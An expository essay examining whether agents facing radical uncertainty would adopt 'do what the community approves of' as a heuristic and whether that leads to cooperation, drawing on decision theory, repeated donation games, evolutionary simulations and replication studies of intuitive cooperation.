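# Do rational agents under radical uncertainty converge on cooperative norms? Reputation and community approval as heuristics

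## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Economists, biologists and philosophers have long asked whether agents that care only about their own ends would come to cooperate without anyone building cooperation into them. Researchers in artificial intelligence now ask the same about the systems they train. One answer is that uncertainty would lead such agents to cooperate. An agent that cannot foresee the results of its acts does better with a heuristic, a simple decision rule that ignores part of the available information, than with elaborate calculation. Doing what the surrounding community approves of is such a rule. If communities mostly approve of conduct that helps their members, an agent that follows the rule will end up cooperating, whatever its own ends are.

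No single author owns this argument. Economists, game theorists and students of cultural evolution each supplied parts of it, and it comes apart into four steps:

1. Under radical uncertainty, simple rules do better than attempts to calculate consequences.
2. "Do what the community approves of" is a good rule of this kind, and a cheap one to follow.
3. A rational agent would arrive at the rule unaided, without anyone programming it in.
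4. The norms that the agent then follows are cooperative.

Here, a norm is a pattern of behaviour that a community upholds by approving when people follow it or disapproving when they break it. A norm is cooperative if the community's members are better off when people generally follow it than when they generally break it.

Each step can hold while the next fails. Simple rules might beat calculation, but the best one might have nothing to do with other people. For example, a farmer facing unpredictable weather may do well to spread her crops over several fields, whatever the neighbours think. Approval might be an excellent guide that an agent never discovers, perhaps because nobody sees its early acts and so nobody reacts to them. And an agent might discover the rule and follow it in a community that approves of blood feuds. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial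 intelligence* (2024), by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, treats norms as behaviour induced by patterns of social approval and disapproval. It holds that such shared standards often help people to cooperate but can also stabilise bad behaviour. On that account, whether a norm is cooperative depends on what the community rewards, and a newcomer's good reasoning does not change that.

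### Risk and radical uncertainty

*Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, by the economist Knight (1921), distinguishes risk from uncertainty. Under risk, the agent knows how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either from calculation or from past statistics. A fire insurer cannot tell which house will burn but can estimate how many in ten thousand will, and can treat the losses as a fixed cost. Under uncertainty, no such group exists because the situation is too close to unique. Radical uncertainty includes both Knight's uncertainty, where the agent cannot give the possible outcomes defensible probabilities, and a worse case, where the agent cannot even list the outcomes.

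*Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* identifies four sources of error. People perceive the present incompletely, infer the future from it unreliably, do not accurately know what their own acts will change, and do not carry out those acts quite as planned.

Knight wrote in the same book that, for a single isolated decision, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable. The person turns an opinion into something like "three chances in five" and treats it as any other odds. This is awkward for the argument, because if it applied to decisions in general, radical uncertainty would give nobody a reason to switch from calculation to rules. But Knight immediately added that hardly any intelligent person treats a decision as absolutely isolated, and that errors in one may offset errors in another. The case for rules therefore has to rest on long runs of decisions, over which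 one way of deciding can turn out better than another even though nobody could have checked any single choice in advance.

The theory that most economists use to define rational choice has a similar boundary. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that an agent whose choices satisfy certain consistency requirements will behave as though it assigned a probability to every state of the world and a utility to every outcome, and chose whatever maximised expected utility. He confined the theory to what he called small worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the distinction with two proverbs that Savage used. In a small world an agent can always look before it leaps, but a large world has some bridges that the agent can cross only when it comes to them.

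Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory beyond a small world. The theory's axioms require the agent's decisions to be consistent with one another, but not its probabilities to be accurate. To become consistent, the agent makes snap judgments, works out what it would believe after each piece of news it might receive, looks for contradictions and revises. It can finish this work in a casino, but not where it has no idea what the possibilities are. Binmore argues that if something then happens that the agent had never thought through, it would be foolish not to think again, even if that means departing from the theory's updating rule.

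This reading is contested, as many economists take Savage's axioms to define rationality everywhere. John Kay and Mervyn King attacked the axiomatic approach in their book *Radical Uncertainty*, and Savage's son replied with *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), which discusses the same two proverbs his father used to frame the issue.

Binmore exempts game theory from his criticism because a game is almost by definition a small world, with its moves and payoffs listed. This also limits what games can prove about the argument. A model can show which norms would hold up given certain payoffs, but radical uncertainty raises the further question of how agents fare when they do not know which game they are in.

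### Two early statements of the argument

*The General Theory of Employment* (Keynes, 1937), a reply to critics of the book Keynes had published the year before, describes how people act when they cannot calculate probabilities. Keynes counted the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead as uncertain in this sense, life expectancy as only slightly uncertain, and roulette as not uncertain. "We simply do not know," he wrote, yet practical people still have to decide, and he listed the main ways they do it. They assume that the present is a better guide to the future than past experience warrants. They take current prices to sum up future prospects correctly. They also know that their own judgment is worthless, so they rely on that of the rest of the world, which is perhaps better informed, and conform to the majority or the average. When everyone is trying to copy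 the others, they arrive at what he called a "conventional judgment".

Keynes's account already contains much of the argument: people who don't know the consequences of their actions and distrust their own forecasts turn to the community. But he was describing economic life, above all investment, and his investors copy behaviour. An investor can follow the market without anyone noticing or approving. Keynes also did not admire the result. If everybody defers to everybody else, the shared judgment contains very little information about the world, and he expected conventions with such a weak basis to collapse suddenly as new fears and hopes took over. His investors do converge on a valuation for a while, but nothing in the process makes that valuation accurate or leads people to treat each other better.

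The second statement concerns rules of conduct in general. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, written in the 1970s, Hayek called rules "a device for coping with our constitutional ignorance". Omniscient people who agreed on the relative importance of their ends would not need them. In a large society nobody can know all the facts that determine an act's outcome, so people rely on a sense of which kinds of conduct are appropriate in which kinds of circumstances. Hayek used "opinion" to mean a lasting view of which kinds of action are desirable, which leads people to approve or disapprove of what particular persons do. He also held that a rule that does good in most cases will do so only if people apply it to every case it covers, including those where it does no good.

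Hayek's account of where rules come from is hard to reconcile with the idea that a rational agent would find them unaided. In his account, nobody adopted the rules because they foresaw the benefits. Groups that practised them did better and displaced other groups, while individuals learned the rules by imitation, often without being able to put them into words. He granted that the rules often brought no recognisable benefit to the person who followed them. A rule that helps a group survive may leave the member who follows it worse off, and a self-interested member who noticed this would have a reason to stop.

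### What "rational" and "converge" can mean

Whether a rational agent would arrive at such rules depends on what kind of rationality it has. An ideal expected-utility maximiser is Savage's agent with unlimited computing power. Its choices are fully consistent and thinking takes it no time or effort, so it gains nothing from a rule being simple. It would do what the community approves of only when that maximised its expected utility.

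A boundedly rational agent has limited time, memory and computing capacity and must decide how to use them. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described such agents, and he called the readiness to accept what one's society teaches and recommends "docility". Claims about simple rules naturally concern these agents, because simple rules save effort as well as guide action. Binmore notes, however, that no formal model exists of how such an agent should divide up its computing capacity. Arguments that a rule is boundedly rational therefore usually rest on evidence that it performs well, without proof that it is the best rule available.

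An agent shaped by selection or training need not reason at all, because evolution, imitation or a learning algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour has succeeded. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, contrasts this "low road" to stable behaviour with a "high road", where players deduce what to do from shared prior beliefs and from the knowledge that everyone is rational, that everyone knows this, and so on. On the low road, strategies with above-average payoffs grow in proportion to their advantage and the others shrink. The equation for this process, the replicator dynamics, describes the average course of biological selection, of people copying the successful, and of some kinds of reinforcement learning. A stable pattern reached this way is weak evidence about what the members of a population would do if they could calculate.

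"Converge" is also ambiguous. It could mean that each community settles on a norm, though different communities may settle on different ones. It could mean that all agents settle on the same norm. Or it could mean that the norm they settle on is cooperative, which is what the argument is meant to establish and does not follow from either of the other two. Traffic illustrates the difference between the first two meanings. Drivers keep to the local side of the road because anyone who switches alone does worse, but countries differ over which side that is.

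In Hawk–Dove, a standard model of conflict that *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* works through, a population converges on a worse outcome than it could have had. Two Doves get 1 each, two Hawks lose 1 each, and when a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 2 and the Dove gets 0. From any mixed starting point, the population moves to half Hawks and half Doves, where the average payoff is one half, although everyone would get 1 if all played Dove. In some other games, such as certain versions of rock–paper–scissors, the population never settles. Each strategy spreads at the expense of the one it beats, then declines as the one that beats it spreads.

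### The donation game

Game theorists have a standard miniature of the conflict between what helps a group and what pays a member. In the donation game, which *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) describes as the benchmark for testing how cooperation evolves, each of two players may pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, with b greater than c. Let b = 3 and c = 1. The agent's payoffs are then:

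| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 0 |

If the partner cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, and *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) calls it each player's dominant action. Uncertainty about the partner does not encourage cooperation here, because an agent that expects a single meeting does not need to guess what the partner will do. Both players defect and get 0, when each could have had 2 if both had cooperated.

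A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. When two players meet only once, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain 1 by defecting. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022) confirms that mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the game played once.

Things change when the two may meet again. Suppose that after every round another follows with probability δ, so that a pairing lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Suppose also that the partner is a conditional cooperator, an agent that cooperates with those who have cooperated and withholds cooperation from the rest, and take the unforgiving sort that never resumes after a defection. An agent that keeps cooperating earns 2 a round, or 2/(1 − δ) in all. One that defects takes 3 at once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation wins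 if 2/(1 − δ) > 3, that is, if δ is greater than one third. In general:

(b − c)/(1 − δ) > b, which simplifies to δ > c/b.

At δ = 0.5, the pair meets twice on average, and cooperation earns 4 while defection earns 3. At δ = 0.2, cooperation earns 2.5, less than defection does.

*The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) derives the same bound, as the exact condition for full cooperation to be an equilibrium among players who respond to what their partner did to them. The bound is slightly higher in small populations, because a lone defector lowers the average payoff of the few cooperators who meet it. With N players, *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) gives the minimum as (b + (N − 1)c)/((N − 1)b + c). In the running example that is 0.43 for ten players and 0.34 for a hundred, and it falls towards c/b as N grows.

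The threshold is only one third because the example assumes a high benefit relative to the cost. Many real opportunities for cooperation have a benefit-to-cost ratio between one and two, according to *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023). At those ratios, the threshold for the chance of another round lies between a half and one. At a cost of 0.95 for a benefit of 1, the pair would have to expect more than twenty rounds. The formula also requires a value for δ. An outside observer who knows that value can work out whether cooperation is worthwhile, but an agent under radical uncertainty may have no way to tell.

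Even well above the threshold, cooperation is only one of several equilibria. The folk theorem of repeated games shows that enough rounds can sustain cooperation, but not that cooperation will arise. Universal defection is an equilibrium at every value of δ, because a lone cooperator among defectors loses 1 and gets nothing back. An agent's best choice therefore depends on whom it is likely to meet. At δ = 0.5, conditional cooperation does better than constant defection only if more than half of the other agents are conditional cooperators. At δ = 0.9, where pairings last ten rounds on average, it does better if more than one in eighteen are.

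Biologists use a stricter standard than equilibrium. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can invade. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* gives two conditions for this. The common strategy must do at least as well against itself as any newcomer does against it, and if a newcomer ties, the common strategy must do strictly better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against its own kind. Defection is evolutionarily stable in a single meeting, because a rare cooperator gets −1 where the defectors get 0. Conditional cooperation in the repeated game is not, even though it keeps out constant defectors when δ is above one third. When everybody cooperates, unconditional cooperators, who cooperate whatever their partner does, behave identically to conditional ones and earn the same, so they can spread by chance. At δ = 0.5, once they make up more than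 a third of the population, a defector earns more than either kind of cooperator, because it can take 3 from each unconditional cooperator in every round.

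## Why uncertainty can favour a simple rule over calculation

An ideal expected-utility maximiser gains nothing from a simple rule, because whenever the rule is right, the maximiser can reach the same answer without it. A simple rule can do better only if agents make mistakes in using information, or if using it takes time, effort or other resources. Economists, psychologists and biologists have studied both possibilities, often using cooperation as the example.

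### When an exception to a rule is worth allowing

In *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983), the economist Ronald Heiner argued that people behave predictably because they are uncertain. An agent's competence usually falls short of the difficulty of its problem. As this gap widens, an agent that adapts its behaviour to each situation will more often adapt it wrongly, so it does better to keep to a small set of responses. According to Living Economics' online summary of the article, which has the same title, economists who expect people always to optimise tend to dismiss such behaviour as anomalous or irrational.

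Heiner's reliability condition tells us when an agent should allow itself an exception to a rule. Suppose that the exception is right on a fraction p of occasions, and that taking it then gains g compared with following the rule. On the other occasions it is wrong, and taking it loses l. The agent cannot tell the two apart perfectly. It takes the exception with probability r when the exception is right, and with probability w when it is wrong. Averaged over all occasions, the exception brings in p × r × g and costs (1 − p) × w × l. It is worth allowing only if the first amount is larger than the second, which rearranges to:

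r/w > (l/g) × (1 − p)/p.

The left side is a ratio that measures how well the agent recognises the right occasion. It equals 1 for an agent that guesses. The right side is the ratio the agent needs, which rises when mistakes do more harm and when the right occasion is rarer.

Suppose an agent in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 cooperates with everyone, but is considering an exception, which is to defect when a meeting looks likely to last only one round. Meetings last either one round or ten, and its partners cooperate until it defects, then never cooperate with it again. In a one-round meeting, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2, so the exception gains 1. In a ten-round meeting, defecting earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, while cooperating earns 20, so the exception loses 17. If half of all meetings last one round, the exception helps only if r/w, the chance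 of recognising a one-round meeting divided by the chance of mistaking a ten-round meeting for one, exceeds 17. An agent that recognises 90% of one-round meetings therefore benefits only if it misjudges fewer than about 5% of the ten-round ones. If it misjudges 10% of them, the exception lowers its average payoff by 0.4 per meeting, and it would do better to ignore what it sees and cooperate with everyone.

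The required ratio falls quickly as single meetings become more common. If one meeting in ten is single, it is 153. If nine in ten are single, it is about 1.9, which even a poor judge of situations could reach. If more than 17 in 18 are single, it is below 1, and even defecting against everyone beats cooperating with everyone.

The same condition can also favour defection. Suppose only one meeting in a hundred continues, and the agent's rule is to defect. The exception "cooperate when this looks like a lasting relationship" gains 17 when right and loses 1 when wrong, but lasting relationships are so rare that r/w must still exceed 5.8 for the exception to be worth making. An agent with worse judgment than that should defect against everyone, including the few partners with whom cooperation would have been better.

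The condition contains five quantities, and an agent under radical uncertainty may not know any of them. Without them, it cannot calculate whether it would do better by following the rule. The condition is therefore more useful for predicting which habits will survive over many decisions, through learning or selection, than for advising the agent. An agent could still use it roughly. If it knows only that a wrong exception to the rule might lose many times what a right one would gain, it has some reason to distrust its own judgment about exceptions.

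### Mistaking a long relationship for a short one

People in experiments often give money to anonymous strangers they will never meet again. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, traced this generosity to the same imbalance between two mistakes. Defecting at the start of a long relationship may forfeit all its benefits, whereas cooperating in a single meeting loses only a little.

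Each simulated population had 500 agents and evolved over 10,000 generations. In each generation, the agents paired off to play a prisoner's dilemma that lasted either one round or several. Before playing, each agent saw a number that tended to be higher when the game would last several rounds, though both kinds of game could produce the same number. An agent that chose to cooperate played tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying its partner's previous move. An agent that chose to defect did so in every round. Agents with higher payoffs left more offspring.

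In the first set of simulations, agents knew what proportion of games were single, combined this correctly with the cue, and believed whichever possibility was more likely. Only their response to that belief evolved. The first generation almost always defected in games it believed were single, but later generations often cooperated. With b = 3, c = 1 and half of the games single, agents that believed a game was single had a 16% chance of being wrong under one set of cues. Agents with that belief evolved to cooperate 87% of the time if repeated games averaged five rounds, and 96% if they averaged ten. Clearer cues cut the chance of error to 7%, but agents still cooperated 47% of the time in games they believed were single when repeated games averaged ten rounds.

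Heiner's condition helps explain why. A 16% chance of error corresponds to an r/w of a little over 5. If partners cooperate in repeated games, defecting is the better choice only when that ratio exceeds 7 in five-round games or 17 in ten-round games. The clearer cues raise the ratio to about 14, which is still below the ten-round threshold but close enough that selection for cooperation would be weak.

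In the second set, agents always acted on their beliefs, but selection could change how much evidence they needed to form one. They evolved to treat most games as repeated, which made their beliefs less accurate but increased their earnings. With the same benefits and cues as in the first example, they cooperated in about 60% of the games that were really single and defected in only 1% of those that were repeated.

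Delton and colleagues ran 3,000 simulations of each kind, varying the benefits, the length of games, the share of single games and the clarity of the cues. In the first set, the clarity of the cues explained only about 1% of the variation in how cooperative agents became, while the chance that a repeated game continued explained about a third. The pattern held when agents defected by accident one time in twenty and played an unforgiving strategy. The simulations left out third parties, but Delton and colleagues expect cooperation to be favoured more strongly if a defection also deterred future partners, because the loss would then extend beyond one relationship.

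However, the agents had only two strategies to choose from, and could enter a long cooperative relationship only by cooperating in the first round. In *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, Zefferman (2013) objected that this restriction produced the result. He repeated the simulations, first with the same two strategies and then with others added, and found that cooperation in single meetings could virtually disappear.

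In the running example, suppose the partner plays tit for tat, and the agent defects in the first round but cooperates from then on. The agent earns 3, then −1 when the partner retaliates, then 2 in each of the remaining eight rounds, for a total of 18, compared with 20 for cooperating throughout. The loss falls from 17 to 2, so if half of all meetings are single, r/w needs to exceed only 2. If the partner overlooks a first defection, the agent earns 21, so it should defect in the first round even when it is certain that the relationship will last.

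Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation*, replied that their model predicts this too. If the best opening move in a long relationship is to defect, an agent loses nothing by mistaking a long relationship for a short one. They had assumed that reciprocity already existed and asked only what uncertainty would add to it.

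The two sides largely agree about the simulations, and their exchange narrows what uncertainty can explain. Not knowing how long a relationship will last can extend cooperation from long relationships to short ones, but only if agents already begin long relationships by cooperating. Repeated games have many other equilibria, and Zefferman concludes that agents do better to adopt the prevailing norms of their own group than to cooperate automatically.

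Real exchanges also let people choose how much to give. *Super-additive cooperation*, the abstract of a talk on why people cooperate in single encounters, reports that repeated interaction alone does not reliably support cooperation when players can vary how much they give. A model in which agents either cooperate fully or defect may therefore make cooperation look easier to sustain than it is.

### Learning too much from too little

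An agent can read each situation correctly and still go wrong by drawing detailed conclusions from a few past cases. Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton, psychologists who study simple decision rules, made this argument in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) with a standard result from statistics. If we imagine a method of prediction learning from many different samples of the same world, its average squared error has three parts:

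total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the distance between the truth and the method's average prediction over all those samples. Variance measures how much its predictions change from one sample to the next. Noise is the unpredictable part, which no method can remove. A flexible method can fit almost any pattern, so its bias is low, but it also fits the accidents of the particular sample (overfitting), so its variance is high. A simple rule has less variance because it responds less to the sample, and a rule that ignores the sample has none.

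For example, suppose that 60% of the people in a town would return a favour, compared with 50% in the surrounding region. A newcomer who assumes the regional figure is off by 0.1, a squared error of 0.01. Another newcomer watches n townspeople and uses the share who return favours. This estimate is unbiased, so its expected squared error equals its variance, 0.6 × 0.4 / n. After four observations that is 0.06, six times the first newcomer's error. The second newcomer needs more than 24 observations to have the lower expected error.

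Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrated the same effect by fitting curves of increasing complexity to small samples of London's daily temperatures in 2000. More complex curves fitted the samples better, but a fairly simple one, a fourth-degree polynomial, best predicted temperatures over the whole year. Simple rules can also perform well in investment, where more is at stake. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), by Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal, compared splitting money equally among all available assets with 14 more elaborate models. None of the models consistently did better across seven datasets. DeMiguel and his colleagues estimated that, for a portfolio of 25 assets, the standard optimising method would need around 3,000 months of data to outperform equal shares.

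But an agent can also give information partial weight. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors* (2018), showed that several well-known heuristics correspond to statistical models with extremely strong prior assumptions. Models with moderately strong assumptions, which reduced the weight of the evidence, predicted better than models that used it fully or ignored it. The newcomer with four observations could give them one-seventh of the weight and the regional figure the rest, reducing the expected squared error to about 0.0086.

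But the newcomer needs to know roughly how much towns differ from their region to choose that weight, and an agent that knows this is not facing radical uncertainty. The statistical argument also assumes that the future will resemble the sample. If the world changes unexpectedly, detailed methods may fail badly because they were fitted to past conditions, but a simple rule's bias may not suit the new conditions either. Bias and variance therefore explain how ignoring information can help, but not which simple rule to follow.

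### Not knowing what cooperation will cost

Van den Berg and Wenseleers (2018), in *Uncertainty about social interactions leads to the evolution of social heuristics*, tested whether uncertainty about payoffs would lead agents to a simple rule, and whether that rule would be cooperative. Each generation in their simulations had 1,000 agents, and each agent played ten rounds with each of ten partners. Cooperating always gave the partner 2. The agent's own payoff from cooperating varied between partners, with every value from −3 to 1 equally likely, so cooperating could leave the agent worse or better off.

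This range covers three kinds of situation. In a quarter of the meetings, cooperating was the better choice for an agent whatever its partner did. In half, the agents faced a prisoner's dilemma. In the remaining quarter, cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff so much that two cooperators did worse than two defectors. Agents observed only a perceived value of the true consequence, which was exact at an uncertainty of 0 and carried no information at 1.

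An agent's genes determined how it used its perception. A context-dependent agent had two ways of playing, one for when the consequence seemed below a certain threshold and one for when it seemed above. A heuristic agent ignored its perception and played the same way with everyone. Both kinds could react to the previous round, and both made a mistake 1% of the time. Van den Berg and Wenseleers tested 100 patterns of mutation at each level of uncertainty, running 50 simulations of 10,000 generations for each combination.

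When uncertainty was below 0.4, on average 10.3% of agents used heuristics at the end, and agents cooperated 46% of the time. When it was above 0.6, 83.3% used heuristics and the cooperation rate was 87%. Well-informed agents tended to cooperate only when they expected to lose little by it. Under high uncertainty, the most common strategy by far was "grim", which nearly always cooperates in the first round and afterwards cooperates only if both players did so in the previous round. Agents that used it cooperated even when they lost more than their partner gained, because they could not identify those cases.

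To find out why cooperation went up, van den Berg and Wenseleers ran further simulations in which the effect of cooperating on an agent's own payoff was fixed at −1, the average of the original range, so that agents always gave up 1 to give their partner 2. The cooperation rate was 85%, close to the 87% under high uncertainty, and grim was again the most common strategy. Agents who could not tell situations apart had evolved to play as if every game were the average one, and in this model the average game happened to favour reciprocity.

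A different range of costs could therefore produce a different rule. In the simulations with a fixed cost, high cooperation evolved only up to a cost of about 1.2. If the costs had run from 1 to 3, two cooperators would have gained nothing from each other in the average game, and by the same reasoning high uncertainty should favour a heuristic of defection. Van den Berg and Wenseleers expect the size and direction of the effect to depend on the social environment and on how agents think. When they removed the agents' ability to react to their partners, the average game was a prisoner's dilemma with no way to reward cooperation, and under high uncertainty the agents evolved to always defect.

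The simulations also suggest that a heuristic may persist after the conditions that favoured it have gone. Van den Berg and Wenseleers tested the most common heuristic against the most common context-dependent strategy. The heuristic could invade a population of context-dependent agents once uncertainty reached 0.6, but the context-dependent strategy could never invade a population using the heuristic, even with perfect information. At most levels of uncertainty, whichever strategy was already common stayed common. This comparison covers only two of the many possible strategies, so it is weak evidence about the rest.

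None of these agents faced radical uncertainty. Individuals could not foresee how much they would lose by a particular act, but the population met the same range of losses for 10,000 generations, long enough for selection to fit a rule to the average. In Knight's terms, the population faced risk. An agent entering an unfamiliar world has no such history to shape its rules, unless it can borrow rules from others who have that history.

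People seem to respond to unknown payoffs in a way that fits the simulations well. Van den Berg, Dewitte and Wenseleers (2020), in *Uncertainty causes humans to use social heuristics and to cooperate more*, gave participants, mostly Belgian university students, a wide range of cooperative interactions and varied their uncertainty about the consequences of cooperating. Participants facing uncertainty used simple strategies across different situations as a result. They also cooperated markedly more than participants without uncertainty, even where cooperation could never benefit them. But the participants already had habits of their own, and an experiment of this kind cannot show whether those habits came from evolution, upbringing or something else.

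Other kinds of uncertainty have the opposite effect. People contribute less when their group must raise a sum to avoid a loss and they do not know how large the sum is. Reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, also cooperate less under some forms of uncertainty.

### When thinking has a price

In all these models, an agent's information is faulty and thinking about it does not reduce the agent's payoff. Adam Bear and David Rand considered the reverse in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* (2016). Their agents could find out for certain whether a game was single or repeated, but only by deliberating, which reduced their payoff by an amount that varied from one occasion to the next. An agent that did not deliberate had to respond intuitively, in the same way to both kinds of game.

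In Bear and Rand's model, selection favoured one of two types of agent, depending on how common repeated games were. If they were rare, agents defected intuitively and never deliberated. If they were common enough, agents cooperated intuitively, deliberated when it took little effort, and defected if they then discovered that the game was single. Deliberation could only reduce cooperation, because an agent that cooperates by default would cooperate in a repeated game anyway and gains from deliberating only when it finds that it can safely defect. Defecting saves it 1 in the running example, so if half of the games are single, deliberating is worth at most 0.5.

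In *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation in cooperation* (2017), Stephan Jagau and Matthijs van Veelen showed that the result depended on Bear and Rand's assumption that the costs of deliberating were distributed evenly over a range. With other distributions, selection can also favour agents that defect intuitively and deliberate to find out when cooperating would benefit them.

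A small example shows how both types can be stable. Suppose deliberation takes almost no effort half of the time and far too much to be worthwhile otherwise. In a repeated game, each player gains 2 if both cooperate and nothing if either defects. A player who cooperates in a single game loses 1. Let q be the share of games that are repeated.

If everyone else cooperates intuitively, all partners cooperate in repeated games. An agent with no time to think then expects to gain 2q from cooperating in repeated games and lose 1 − q in single games, so it should cooperate if q is greater than one third. If everyone else defects intuitively, partners cooperate in repeated games only when they have deliberated, which happens half of the time. The expected gain from cooperating in repeated games falls to q, so the agent should defect if q is less than one half. When q is between one third and one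 half, members of either population have a reason to keep their existing intuition. Limits on deliberation can therefore support either a cooperative habit or a selfish one, and which one develops may depend on what others are already doing.

Much of this difference disappears when deliberation always takes very little time or effort, because both types then nearly always deliberate, cooperating in repeated games and defecting in single ones. An agent that can calculate easily therefore has little reason to follow a simple rule just to save effort. In the cases Delton and colleagues studied, however, agents could not resolve the uncertainty by thinking longer. Agents may also avoid calculation because people who help without stopping to calculate can seem more trustworthy.

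### Cooperation under time pressure

The social heuristics hypothesis holds that people cooperate out of intuitive habit. According to FORRT's *Social Heuristics Hypothesis*, a chapter of teaching material for researchers, people find that helping others usually benefits them in daily life, develop a habit of it, and carry that habit into unfamiliar situations where helping brings no reward. If people do have this habit, making them decide quickly should make them more cooperative.

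David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported evidence for this in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012). In their experiments, groups of four people could each keep some money or contribute it to a common pot, which the experimenters increased and shared out equally. Participants who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than those who had to wait at least ten seconds.

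*Registered Replication Report* (2017), by Samantha Bouwmeester, Peter Verkoeijen and colleagues, presents the results of 21 research teams repeating one of these experiments under a plan they had agreed in advance. When the analysis included everyone assigned to a condition, people under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait. In the original data, the same analysis showed that people under time pressure contributed 8.6 points more.

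The replication showed a large difference only when the analysis excluded participants who had not kept to the time limits, as the original analysis had. Time pressure then appeared to raise contributions by about 10 points. But almost two thirds of the people under time pressure had answered too late, while fewer than one in ten of those told to wait had answered too early. Excluding them means comparing the fastest third of one group with nearly all of the other, and fast deciders may have been more generous to begin with. Bouwmeester and colleagues concluded that the pattern was consistent with this kind of selection and no effect of time pressure.

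Reviews of the wider literature disagree. Rand's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016) combined 67 studies that encouraged either intuition or deliberation in various ways. It found 17.3% more cooperation under intuition when cooperating could not benefit the participant, and no significant difference when it could. *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (2020), by Amanda Kvarven, Eirik Strømland and colleagues, examined 82 experiments with more than 29,000 participants. It found a much smaller overall effect, and no detectable effect after excluding six experiments that had told people to rely on emotion over reason. Telling people to follow their emotions may also suggest that they ought to be generous, so these six experiments are poor evidence about what people do by habit.

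The evidence for an automatic habit of cooperating is therefore weak. This weakness does not count against the experiment by van den Berg and colleagues, which varied what people knew about the payoffs rather than how fast they had to decide. A person who does not know what they would lose by acting can think for a long time and still settle on a simple rule.

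## Why the approval of others might be that rule

Doing what the neighbours approve of lets an agent draw on other people's knowledge, including knowledge of situations it has never faced. Approval also gives the agent some idea of how others will treat it afterwards. These are better reasons to choose approval than saving effort, since "always defect" and "repeat what worked yesterday" also take little thought to follow.

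### What calculation would take

An agent's best act depends on what the agents around it will do, and they face the same difficulty. Game theorists usually deal with this by looking for an equilibrium. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one if players may randomise, but his proof gives no fast way to find one.

In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009), Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium of a three-player game, even to a close approximation, is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. Every problem in this class has a solution, but the known general methods can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A fast method for finding equilibria would solve all of these problems quickly, and most computer scientists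 doubt that one exists. The result also holds for two-player games.

Christian Borgs, Jennifer Chayes and colleagues showed in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2008) that repeating a game with three or more players does not make equilibria easy to find, even though, by the folk theorem, repeated games have many of them. They converted any single-round game into a repeated game with one extra player, so that a fast method for finding an equilibrium of the repeated game would also find one for the original. Part of the difficulty lies in the threats that hold a repeated agreement together. Two players who want to punish a third must find the combination of moves that hurts the third most, which is itself a hard problem. With only two players, punishment is straightforward and equilibria are easy to find.

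Reading approval is much less work. Suppose that 80% of a community would approve of an act. An agent that watches five members react has a 94% chance of seeing most of them approve. If only 60% would approve, that chance falls to 68%, and the agent needs to watch about forty members to raise it to 90%. These figures don't depend on the number of players in the game or the complexity of its payoffs.

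But the hardness results concern the worst case, and an equilibrium is easy to find in many games, including the repeated donation game. The difficulty in that game is knowing which equilibrium to expect, which the theorems do not address. An agent can also act well without finding an equilibrium. If it can predict what the others will do, it needs only a good reply, which is often much easier to find.

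The theorems also limit what approval can achieve. If following approval quickly led every community to an equilibrium in every game, a community would be a fast method for computing equilibria, and the theorems make such a method unlikely. Approval is therefore unlikely to be a shortcut to the equilibrium that calculation would find. An agent that reads its neighbours' reactions learns what behaviour the community has settled on, which may be an equilibrium or only a habit.

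### What a reaction tells an agent

An agent could also learn from the results of its own acts. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, a philosophical paper, compares this with learning from approval and disapproval, which come sooner than most consequences, do less harm, and are directed at a particular act. Someone who learns from experience that a mushroom is poisonous may die, whereas a scolded child is only upset. A farmer whose crop fails cannot easily tell whether the technique, the seed, the soil or the weather was to blame, but a knowledgeable onlooker can frown at the technique while the farmer is using it.

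An agent can also learn things from people's reactions that it could not learn by copying what they do. If nobody in a village eats a certain red berry, a newcomer cannot tell from this whether the berry is poisonous or just sour. The newcomer would learn more by reaching for one and watching the villagers' faces.

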